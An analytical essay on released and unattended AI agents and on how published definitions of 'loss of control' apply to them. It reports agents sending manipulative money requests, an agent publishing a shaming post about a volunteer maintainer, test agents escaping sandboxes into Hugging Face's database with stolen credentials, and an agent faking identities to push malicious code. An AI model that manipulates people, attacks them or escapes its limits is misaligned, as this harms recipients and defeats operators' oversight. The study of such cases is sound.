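Many agents wrote that they needed money to keep running. One called Yun told the news site Futurism that nobody had ordered its service in 26 days, and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me" because every action drained its budget. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child. Yun's balance may well have been low, since 26 days at the average rate would use about 6,000 tokens. But running out would only have put it into a recoverable state, and its user could have topped it up. One $20 sale would have paid for nearly three months if the platform took no cut.

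### Who told the agents to ask for money

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most of them asked for a donation or for paid work. Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. Cameron Berg, an AI researcher, called one message the first manipulative email he'd received from an AI. According to Tangermann, Tang told Berg that neither iLands nor any human had specified whom the message should target or how to frame it.

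Nobody outside the company has seen the logs, but the claim is plausible, because the emails were too varied to come from one template. It is also narrow, because PawLogic designed the agents to stop when their money ran out, gave them a way to email strangers, and said it wanted them to "earn their own living". The user added a purpose and a personality. The model then only had to infer that a stranger might pay. ChaosGPT's operator typed its goals as a numbered list, whereas the goal of earning money on iLands came largely from the budget, which applied to every agent whatever its user had asked for.

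PawLogic also advertised its agents' lack of direction. Its press release, *iLands launches*, describes agents spending their own tokens on virtual candles for an agent that had run out of tokens, and the company stressed that nobody had scripted this. Co-founder Lijin Chen later told Nature that the company hadn't expected agents to approach researchers about working together. That may be so, but a company that sells unscripted behaviour can't easily disclaim responsibility when its agents send an unscripted email.

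Smith complained in public on 10 September. The next day, in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he reported that over a dozen messages had arrived in three days and that Tang had not answered his request for comment. By 15 September Tang had apologised to Sebo, and the emails carried a working unsubscribe link. Tang's apology therefore came at most five days after Smith's complaint, but others may have complained earlier, since Futurism's first emails came around the start of August. No user who created one of these agents is known to have responded.

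More attentive users might not have prevented much of this. A user who checked on an agent would probably have found one polite email to a professor, and only the company could see that dozens of other agents had written to the same person. Tang seems to have recognised this, because he promised to look at "cross-agent deduplication" and limits on how often agents could send email.

### ColonistOne's letters to researchers

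Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, helped build The Colony, a social network for AI agents. In February 2026 he gave an agent called ColonistOne the job of marketing the network, along with an email address and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude and keeps about 460 memory notes in files on Parnell's disk. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Introducing ColonistOne*, it calls itself Chief Marketing Officer and claims to be on more than 120 platforms.

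The agent sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September, according to *Strange new world* in the Hindustan Times, which interviewed Parnell by video and the agent by email. It averaged about 23 a day, under a cap of 50. Around 50 of the emails pitched stories to journalists. Almost all the rest went to researchers. Each of these described a problem from the agent's own work and asked whether the agent had reinvented a result in the researcher's field and, if not, what it should read.

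This is very different from marketing a social network, and Parnell called it "rather unexpected". About 60 researchers replied, fewer than three for every hundred emails. Some answered the questions, some were angry or told the agent not to write again, and some tried to break it. The agent told the newspaper it had not written again to people who objected.

Parnell knew about the emails and let them continue. He said he wanted to give the agent "creative autonomy to do his task his way" and had come to trust it since February. He calls the agent "him" and thinks of it as a well-behaved 32-year-old. He also had little financial reason to step in. ColonistOne costs $80 to $100 a month to run, so even if it had done nothing else that summer, each email would have cost him less than 15 cents.

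The first known refusal came from an automated filter at The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers. Easton's *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, a post signed by ColonistOne, reports that the filter had permanently blocked the agent's address by early June. Later, a professor bypassed the agent and complained to Parnell. The agent then emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy". There is no report that Parnell replied to the professor or told the agent to stop. In the roughly three months between the newsletter's block and the last email, no human is known to have responded to any complaint.

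It is unclear why the emails stopped. The agent told Hindustan Times that its notes contained no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell, and that its detailed session logs had been automatically deleted after 30 days. The agent's account is weak evidence, but it fits what Parnell said.

ColonistOne was less neglected than this suggests, because it acts only during sessions that Parnell starts. Each time he started one, he made a small decision to let it continue. But he mostly didn't direct or check the emails it then sent.

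### MJ Rathbun and the volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a minor speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib required contributions to come from people. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, dated 11 February, which accused him by name of prejudice.

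Willison (2026) linked to Shambaugh's reply on 12 February. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that the agent had tried to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. He could not complain privately because nothing on the account indicated who ran it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, after Shambaugh had published three posts about the incident. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one it runs on. It had its own accounts and worked on a schedule with very little supervision. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have asked for the attack or read it before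 the agent published it.

A human therefore responded within about a week of the complaint, but by then the operator could no longer undo some of the damage. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* reports that press coverage of the incident included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* questions whether the person who came forward was the operator. If they were, their admission that they ran the agent deserves more weight than their statement that they hadn't read the post, because that statement excuses them.

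### Who could have stopped them

The table applies the usual checks to the three cases.

| Control point | iLands agents | ColonistOne | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | PawLogic; each model company for its own models | Parnell, Anthropic | Operator; each model company for its own models |
| Server or computer | PawLogic and any hosting firm | Parnell | Operator and any hosting firm |
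| Code and instructions | PawLogic; the user for purpose and personality | Parnell | Operator |
| Accounts | PawLogic for email; X for agents that post there | Parnell, email provider, GitHub | Operator, GitHub |
| Money | PawLogic, which keeps the token balances | Parnell, who pays the bill | Presumably the operator |
| Approval of outputs | PawLogic could add it | Parnell, who chose not to use it | Operator, who says they did not use it |
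| Best evidence of control | Unsubscribe link added after complaints: strong | Parnell's interview: moderate | Anonymous statement: moderate at best |

The unsubscribe link is strong evidence that PawLogic can alter what its agents send, because anyone who received an email could see the change. A company that can do that can almost certainly switch its agents off. PawLogic has less control over what they do while running. Chen conceded that the platform couldn't guarantee that it would stop malicious behaviour, especially if users encouraged it.

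No operator in these cases is known to have given up or lost a control point. GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, and could have removed them even if the operator had never come forward.

### How neglect differs from permanent release and escape

An agent is neglected if somebody can still stop or redirect it but nobody is checking what it does. It is permanently released if its operator also gives up the means of stopping it, as Marta eventually did. An escaped agent is one that has got past a limit, and none of the three agents is known to have done so. ColonistOne stayed under its daily cap, and Yun wrote that it had left one publication alone because of the publication's policy against AI-written submissions. MJ Rathbun ran into Matplotlib's rule, but the rule held because Shambaugh rejected the code. No known instruction barred MJ Rathbun from publishing the blog post.

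These differences matter most when someone complains. A complaint can end neglect if it reaches the operator. After a permanent release, the operator can't do anything about the agent, so the complaint has to go to a hosting firm or a platform. After an escape, the operator is probably already trying to stop the agent and may welcome the information.

The degree of neglect also depends on what the operator knows. MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to have known about the attack until it was public. If that is true, it is the clearest case of neglect of the three. On iLands, individual users may have known nothing about the emails, but the company knew they were a burden by the time recipients complained. Parnell knew throughout, so his case is closer to permission than to neglect, although the difference may not matter much to the researchers who told the agent to go away.

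Being able to stop an agent limits the harm only if the operator reacts quickly compared with the agent. If ColonistOne's operator had taken a week longer to stop it, the agent could have sent up to 350 more emails, which is a nuisance. MJ Rathbun did harm with a single post. An operator who checked every evening could have taken the post down the same day, but Shambaugh and others might already have read it. Approving posts in advance would have prevented the harm, unlike the ability to shut the agent down.

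An unattended agent can also become orphaned, like the agents whose owners have died, without anybody deciding that it should. This happens if an operator who never logs in loses the last way to stop it. The agent's behaviour need not change at that point.

### Why recipients cannot tell

Someone who receives an email from an AI agent sees only the text and the sender's address. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". The sender wrote that it had a rented server, a crypto wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It also listed three rules, one of which forbade it to claim to be human.

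If all this was true, somebody had set up a short experiment with clear limits and would presumably check the result the next day. But the same email could have come from an agent whose operator had forgotten about it, an escaped agent trying to get money for a new server, or a person amusing themselves. Schneier's readers asked how autonomous such senders really are, and we can't tell from the email alone.

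Requests for money don't help distinguish them either. According to Inc. Russia, an iLands agent offered to make the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and wrote that the money would help it "survive". Such a request might come from an agent in danger of running out of money, or from one whose operator could top up its account at any time.

The sender's address is more useful. Smith could trace the emails he received to iLands because they came from the company's domain, so he knew whom to ask, though he got no answer at first. If an agent uses a free email account, the address doesn't show whom to ask, but the email provider can still close the account.

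The best way for a recipient to test whether anyone controls an agent is to complain. If a human replies and the agent's behaviour changes, somebody has control. Silence is inconclusive, since the operator may be on holiday. A reply alone may also prove nothing. For example, the professor who wrote to Parnell got a reply from ColonistOne.

In late February 2026 an agent emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, about his paper on whether AI models can detect their own lack of consciousness. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* identifies the agent as a system built at Stanford, with memory and web access, that contacted researchers on its own. A well-informed email doesn't prove that anyone is supervising the agent, because such a system can find a paper and write about it without supervision.

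Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, received a request from an iLands agent for his data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent said it was an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because he couldn't tell where the data would end up or who would benefit.

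## What published definitions of loss of control say about these cases

The people who ran the unattended agents of 2026 could still have switched them off. Anyone who says those agents were out of control therefore needs a definition under which an agent can be out of control even if someone could switch it off. Many definitions exist, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no common meaning when they compared them for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that authors often don't say what control is or what exactly people lose.

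Whether a released agent counts as loss of control depends on a few words in each definition. Comparing it with an escaped agent makes the effect of those words easier to see.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, reconstructs the incident from the companies' disclosures. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had confined them to an isolated test environment and given them a challenge called ExploitGym. They found an unknown security flaw, broke out, used stolen credentials, and reached Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. It detected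 and contained the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences.

OpenAI had set a limit and meant it to hold, though not very firmly. Some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

The same commentary describes a smaller case in which an OpenAI model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could open a public request on GitHub. MJ Rathbun also opened a public request on GitHub, but its operator had set it up to do that.

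### Definitions that look for a broken limit

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that "the human operator is no longer able" to prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The definition requires both the divergence and the operator's inability to correct it.

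Marta can no longer stop her invented agent after her last certificate expired on 12 August, but she had authorised everything it does, so it meets only the condition about the operator. The Hugging Face agents clearly broke their constraints, but OpenAI may have been able to stop them all along without knowing that it needed to. The institute's account mentions no failed attempt by OpenAI to stop them.

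The institute also has a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms"). The scale tracks seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 a consistent pattern of incidents, and Level 4 widespread incidents and measurable harm.

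On 6 August the institute placed the Hugging Face break-in at Level 2, along with tests by the UK AI Security Institute and incidents involving Anthropic's models. Only Level 5 resembles the institute's definition of loss of control, so a Level 2 rating is not a finding that control was lost. The levels are also hard to apply. The description of Level 4 includes three or more signs appearing in a single case, yet the institute rated one of the UK tests Level 2 after finding three signs in it. Presumably an incident must also meet the other conditions for Level 4.

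A released agent can show these signs without meeting the definition. In that UK test, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, and the institute counted this as manipulation. The agent MJ Rathbun, using a single identity, tried to shame a maintainer into accepting a harmless change. This could reasonably count as the same sign, even though Rathbun's operator could have shut it down at any time.

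*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Because "unintended" describes the consequences, an agent released deliberately can still meet this definition. If MJ Rathbun's operator is truthful, they did not want the attack on Shambaugh, so that case fails the definition only because one blog post is not potentially catastrophic.

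Under this wording, if ChaosGPT had somehow destroyed humanity, the outcome would not have been unintended, at least on paper, because its operator had typed it in as a goal.

"Unintended" is also hard to apply, because a person can intend a task without intending the way an agent does it. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth on the Anthropic incidents, in which Claude got into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. Seth said the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He was right about the task, but the instructions falsely described the setting as a simulation without internet access, and nobody had meant Claude to attack real organisations. With a released agent, it is harder to tell which methods are unintended. If an operator's only instruction is to become famous, it is difficult to name a method that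 the instruction rules out.

### What California's law covers

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things, two of which are helping somebody make or release a weapon of mass destruction and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

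An agent can't evade control that nobody is trying to exercise, so "evading" excludes most released agents. But the remaining item covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This applies even if nobody set a limit, so the law could cover an agent whose operator had stopped supervising it. The pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagined would qualify if its victims lost more than a billion dollars, since the law counts theft by false pretences and includes intangible property.

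Elsewhere, the law lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a "critical safety incident". A single injury is enough, but the law does not define loss of control. If an unattended agent's actions led to an injury, the developer would have to decide whether the user's inattention counted as loss of control, and would have 15 days to report the incident if it did.

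California's frontier model disclosure law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it requires the company that trained the model, not the person who released the agent, to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that members of the public can report incidents too. A stranger hurt by a released agent could therefore report it.

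### Definitions that ask who can still step in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control by the result. General-purpose AI must be running "outside of anyone's control", and getting control back must be "extremely costly or impossible". "Anyone" includes hosting firms, platforms and model companies as well as the operator, so an agent doesn't meet the definition if even one person can shut it down. That excludes ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal and all the unattended agents. It also excludes the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face contained it.

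Marta's agent is the hardest case, because its three hosting firms could stop it only by acting together. Persuading them might take only a few emails, which would not be "extremely costly". If one firm refused, or nobody could identify the firms, the agent might meet the definition even if it did no harm beyond losing Marta's money.

A resolver who read the rest of the chapter might be less willing to include Marta's case. The chapter accepts that someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice, because they think less human control would be better, or because they have become emotionally attached to AI systems. But the scenarios it describes involve highly capable systems undermining oversight, and Marta's agent didn't do that, since she removed the oversight herself. The chapter also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to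 rely on AI for its important decisions, and one hobbyist's trading bot doesn't fit that description either.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition on the grounds that it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. But the definition is broader than that, because it mentions the cost of regaining control and not the harm done in the meantime. An agent that can do very little could meet it if the agent were impossible to stop.

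The wording of the 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", would cover more agents. If nobody knew where an agent was running, there might be no clear path to stopping it, even if it would be easy to shut down once found. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that phrase. It covers scenarios that range from accidental to intentional and explicitly includes passively ceding control, so it is the definition that best supports counting Marta's agent. By contrast, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) limits its study to "unintentional" loss of control, which a footnote defines as unintended by humans, so Marta's agent would fall outside it.

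### "Direct, modify, or shut down"

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they are complying with the AI Act. The code's definition of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues quote it, is about humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample safety plan on the website of the evaluation group METR, copies the wording.

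The word "ability" excludes neglect, because someone who could direct an agent but doesn't bother still has the ability to do so. The word "or" is ambiguous. In ordinary English, a person who has lost the ability to read, write or speak has probably lost all three. On that reading, TEE_HEE was never out of control, because its builders could have cut the power at any time. But Stix and colleagues take the literal wording to cover any system that people can't reliably direct. TEE_HEE would then count as out of control for seven days, because nobody could tell it what to post or change its code. They point out that this broader reading would also cover everyday failures. One AI coding tool deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that was asked only to find the cheapest option bought it.

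Stix and colleagues argue that the code's drafters can't have meant to include such small failures, because the code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", one with a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, supports this reading by directing readers who are in doubt about the list of risks to consider the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. These criteria would exclude every released agent described so far.

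The word "model" causes a different problem, because the chapter applies to companies that provide the most advanced models, "not AI systems", while a released agent is a system built around a model. Anyone can copy a downloadable model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. On a literal reading, humans lose the ability to shut such a model down on the day its developer publishes it, even if nobody ever builds an agent with it. The drafters can hardly have meant that either. For a released agent, the useful question is who can shut down the copy it runs on, which the code's wording doesn't address.

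### Apollo's three grades of harm

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by sorting incidents by how bad they are. Severity is the number of people an incident affects and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which includes both preventing the AI from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) summarises the resulting grades:

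- *Deviation*: the incident causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: the incident does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the harm is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They put the boundary at $1.4 billion in economic damage. They reached that figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion.

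To place incidents on a scale from 0 to 100, they use the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The large number is $550 trillion, their figure for human extinction. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. If Marta's agent lost its whole initial fund of $3,600, the loss would score 24. GOAT's peak market value of $1.3 billion would score just under 62, but that was a paper value, not damage.

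The method suits disasters better than released agents, because it uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues think the two are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, but Marta's agent does little harm and is very hard to stop. Its low score would reflect the harm but not the difficulty of stopping it, which is the reason for discussing the agent.

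Their argument for excluding small incidents also has a weak point. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 for which they could estimate an economic cost. The cheapest cost about $30 billion, so they inferred that writers don't use "loss of control" for small events. But economists mostly estimate the cost of large disasters, so small incidents were less likely to be among the 12. The gap between $1.4 billion and $30 billion also doesn't show that the threshold should be the lower figure.

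Apollo's report covers the deliberate handover of power with its term "state of vulnerability", a condition in which an AI system has enough capability, access and permission that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Society can reach this state because humans choose to grant the access or because an AI system expands its own. In these terms, a deliberate release is a step towards loss of control, but the hobbyists' agents had nowhere near enough capability or access to create a state of vulnerability.

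### Verdicts

The table is based on the wording of each definition and leaves out legal limits on which models or companies a rule covers. "The sealed agent" means Marta's agent after 12 August, and "the unattended agent" means MJ Rathbun.

| Definition | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | Sealed agent | Unattended agent | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | No: the operator asked for the harm | No: Ayrey filtered its posts and held its money | No: not potentially catastrophic | No: unintended, but not potentially catastrophic | Arguable: oversight failed, but catastrophe was a remote prospect |
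| Stix and colleagues | No: almost no harm | No: no harm on the required scale | No: hard to stop, but too little harm | No: it harmed one person's reputation | No: a deviation, since people contained it |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No: it broke no limit its operator had set | No: Ayrey could always step in | No: Marta cannot stop it, but it broke no limit | No: it broke no known limit of its operator's | Arguable: it broke limits, but OpenAI may still have been able to stop it |
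| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No: the operator or OpenAI could stop it | No: Ayrey could stop it | Borderline: only three hosts together can stop it | No: the operator could stop it | No: Hugging Face contained it |
| EU code of practice | No: the operator could end or restart it | No: Ayrey could do all three things | Yes, if losing one ability is enough: nobody can direct it | No: the operator could do all three things | Yes, if losing reliable direction is enough |
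| SB 53 (catastrophic risk) | No: it evaded nobody and hurt nobody | No: Ayrey was in control | No: there was no control left to evade | No: unsupervised, but no listed crime on that scale | No: it evaded OpenAI, but without the required harm |

### The words that cause the disagreement

The definitions all agree on ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal. They differ mainly on Marta's sealed agent, depending on whether they describe what the AI did or what humans can still do. "Diverges" and "evading" refer to an AI acting against a limit, which Marta's agent did not do. "Outside of anyone's control" and "losing the ability" describe the position humans are in, however they got there, so they could cover an agent whose operator threw away the keys on purpose. Some people would reply that she gave up the ability instead of losing it, which depends on what she meant to do.

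None of the definitions covers the unattended agents in these cases, but the reasons differ. Stix and colleagues noticed that some definitions use the word "control" and others "oversight". Definitions based on "control" or "ability" exclude an agent if its operator could have intervened, however little the operator monitored it. Oversight is something people actually do, so neglect can count as a failure of it. RAND's definition excludes MJ Rathbun only because the harm was too small. It could include an unattended agent that did much more damage, even though people could still control that agent.

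The definitions also differ on whose control matters. The Institute for Security and Technology refers to control by the operator, SB 53 to control by the developer or user, and the Safety Report to control by anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* refers to developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Under that definition, Truth Terminal might have been out of control from Meta's point of view, since Meta had no say in what Ayrey did with its model. But Ayrey trained the bot further, so he could reasonably claim to be its developer too.

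A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control with a loose list that includes an AI system pursuing goals "different from those intended by human designers or operators". ChaosGPT pursued the goal its operator gave it, but it could still qualify because of the word "or", since OpenAI never intended its model to pursue the destruction of humanity. Under this wording, a loss of control can occur whenever a user and a developer want different things.

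*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, may have the most inclusive definition. Under it, loss of control occurs if an AI system fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or if humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The Hugging Face agents meet the first condition, unless solving the challenge by any means counts as what OpenAI intended. Marta's agent meets the second condition, regardless of what Marta wants.

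The glossary also suggests borrowing two tests from international law, which uses them to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning the group's actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof of direct orders for the particular acts. The two tests lead to different results for ColonistOne. Parnell paid for the agent, gave it its job and started its sessions, which comes close to overall control, but nobody has reported that he ordered any of the 2,150 emails.

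## Whether control can be lost by someone who gave it up

People disagree about whether Marta lost control of her sealed agent on 12 August or gave it up. They disagree partly about what "lose" means, but also about whose control counts and whether the agent's purpose matters.

Suppose Viktor did everything Marta did, on the same dates and with the same software, except that he gave his agent a different goal. His agent also runs on three hosts, pays its bills from a wallet with enough money to last until the end of April 2027, and obeyed a stop certificate until 12 August. Marta told her agent to trade cryptocurrency and post about it. Viktor told his to ruin the bakery of Elena, his former business partner, by posting invented reviews about mice and sending false complaints to her suppliers. Neither operator can stop their agent any more, and in both cases the three hosts could stop it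 only by acting together.

### Giving something up and losing it

The simplest argument that neither operator lost control is about the word "lose":

1. A person loses something only if they had it and meant to keep it.
2. Marta and Viktor had control of their agents but didn't mean to keep it.
3. Therefore neither of them lost control.

Ordinary usage gives some support to the view that control given up on purpose isn't lost, since someone who gives a coat to a charity shop hasn't lost the coat. But both operators could have stopped their agents until the certificates expired, so they did have control to lose. That means a 2021 argument by Lee, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, doesn't apply to them. Lee uses the point that people can't lose what they never had to argue against the whole idea of losing control of AI.

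The weak part of the argument is the claim that a person can only lose something they meant to keep. A boxer who takes a bribe to go down in the fourth round has still lost the fight, and people lose weight on purpose. Giving away a coat seems different because somebody else now has it. If Marta had passed her certificate to her sister, she would have given up control in the same way, and her sister could have stopped the agent. Letting the certificate expire was more like throwing the coat into the sea, where it is lost even if we hesitate to say that its owner lost it.

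A better version of the argument is that giving up control can be a way of using it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an organisation may have to give up control over details to get what it wants overall, as when a company lets its specialists work out their own methods. Nous Research, for example, got the proof it wanted about TEE_HEE's posts only by giving up the password.

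But Nous Research knew that it would get the password back. Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live, could also count on them to untie him. Marta and Viktor made no arrangement to regain control of their agents. Each may have released an agent to serve a larger aim, but neither can withdraw it if it stops serving that aim.

### Misuse

Another argument applies only to Viktor's agent:

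1. Loss of control happens when an AI does something that the people running it did not want.
2. Viktor wanted the attack on the bakery and told his agent to carry it out.
3. Therefore the attack is misuse and not loss of control.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* seems to support this in how it classifies ChaosGPT. It sorts risks by cause, which is intentional for malicious use and internal, meaning within the AI system itself, for "rogue AIs". ChaosGPT appears under malicious use, in a passage on unleashing AI agents, and not in the chapter on rogue AIs.

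However, that same passage says malicious people could create rogue AIs on purpose, and it presents ChaosGPT as a glimpse of what more advanced ones might do. The paper's summary also lists the deliberate spread of "uncontrolled AI agents" as a form of malicious use. Its categories therefore describe how an agent got loose and leave open whether anyone can still control it. Viktor's agent can be both a case of misuse and out of control. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety risks, also puts ChaosGPT under malicious use, but it cites the *Overview* and uses nearly the same heading, so it adds little independent support.

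Suppose Marta's agent launches a pyramid scheme like the one Marino and Juels imagined. She told it to make money but would have forbidden this method. She meant no harm, so "misuse" fits badly. If her deliberate release also rules out loss of control, the harm belongs in neither category. The *Overview* partly fills this gap by discussing recklessness alongside malice, and it warns that unleashed agents could cause mass destruction even if nobody told them to harm anyone. But few people would call Marta, a retired programmer with a trading bot, a malicious actor.

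Keeping the two labels apart is useful in practice. Forecasters may want to count loss-of-control incidents to measure how well developers keep AI systems within limits. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence of that, but Viktor's agent is not, because it broke no limit. The *Overview* also proposes remedies for malicious use, such as checking customers' identities, that would do little about an agent that breaks out of a test. Once an agent is loose and sealed, though, the label makes little difference to anyone trying to stop it, since they have to find the three hosts either way.

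### A fire lit on purpose

People who think a released agent can be out of control often compare it to a fire:

1. A fire is out of control if it is spreading and nobody can contain it, whoever lit it and why.
2. An agent can also go on acting when nobody can contain it.
3. Therefore an agent that someone released on purpose can be out of control.

The best reply is that this describes the agent, not anything that happened to its operator. When an arsonist burns down a warehouse, the fire is out of control, but it would be odd to say that he lost control of it, because he got exactly what he wanted. So the comparison shows that an agent can be out of control even when someone released it on purpose, but it doesn't show that the person who released it lost control of it.

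It also depends on the fire being dangerous. If a candle is burning in a room that nobody can unlock, nobody can put it out, but we wouldn't normally call it out of control if there is nothing nearby to catch fire, because it will simply burn down. Marta's agent is somewhat like the candle, since it should stop when its money runs out. It is less predictable, because it chooses its own next step and might use a lucky profit to rent more servers. But until it does something like that, the comparison gives only a weak reason to call it out of control.

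The comparison fits Viktor's agent better, because it does damage every week, but he ordered that damage. A farmer who burns stubble behind a firebreak controls a fire he lit on purpose, and people say it is out of control when it crosses the firebreak. Viktor never set a limit for his agent to cross. Anyone who calls it out of control must therefore mean that nobody, Viktor included, can stop it from doing harm.

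### People who never agreed

Elena had no say in any of this, and that suggests another argument:

1. The people an agent affects usually have no say in its release.
2. An operator can give up their own control but not other people's.
3. Therefore an operator's willingness doesn't settle whether control has been lost.

The *Overview* describes the general problem. If many people can release something dangerous, the least cautious of them decides for everybody, even if most of the others would have refused.

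*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" whose outcome isn't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It adds that we always have to ask who is in control and at what level, because one person can control a situation in which another has lost control. Staying in business was an attainable goal for Elena until the false reviews started, so in this sense she has lost control of her bakery, though she never had any control over the agent. The paper also says that humans can lose control just because an AI disrupts things, even if the AI gains none. Marta's agent, by contrast, has so far taken little from anybody, except perhaps the traders who dealt with it.

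This argument proves too much, because if Viktor had paid twenty people to write the same reviews, Elena would have lost control of her business in the same way without any AI. The paper accepts this sort of consequence and says that loss of control, as it defines it, has long existed. Missing consent also doesn't show that nobody can stop an agent. The researchers who received emails from iLands agents hadn't agreed to them either, and PawLogic could have switched the agents off. Viktor wronged Elena by releasing the agent without her agreement, but he would have wronged her just as much if he had kept the certificate.

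A narrower version of the argument is stronger. Until 12 August, Elena could have asked a court to order Viktor to use his certificate. After that date, such an order was useless. A court could still act against the hosting firms, but only if it could identify all three and they were within its reach. So Elena had some protection, would have wanted to keep it, and lost most of it when Viktor let the certificate expire. That is a loss even if people can lose only what they meant to keep.

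The same is true of the people Marta's agent might harm, although none of them has yet had a reason to sue. The argument doesn't work if no court could ever have found the operator, because then the public had no such protection to lose.

### An operator who changes their mind

Suppose Viktor and Elena make peace in October. He tries the old certificate, which does nothing, and writes to the three hosting firms. Two close their servers. The third doesn't answer, and the copy it hosts starts replacements elsewhere.

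1. Someone has lost control of an agent if they could once have stopped it, now want to stop it, and can't.
2. This is true of Viktor from October.
3. Therefore Viktor has lost control of his agent, even though he gave that control up willingly.

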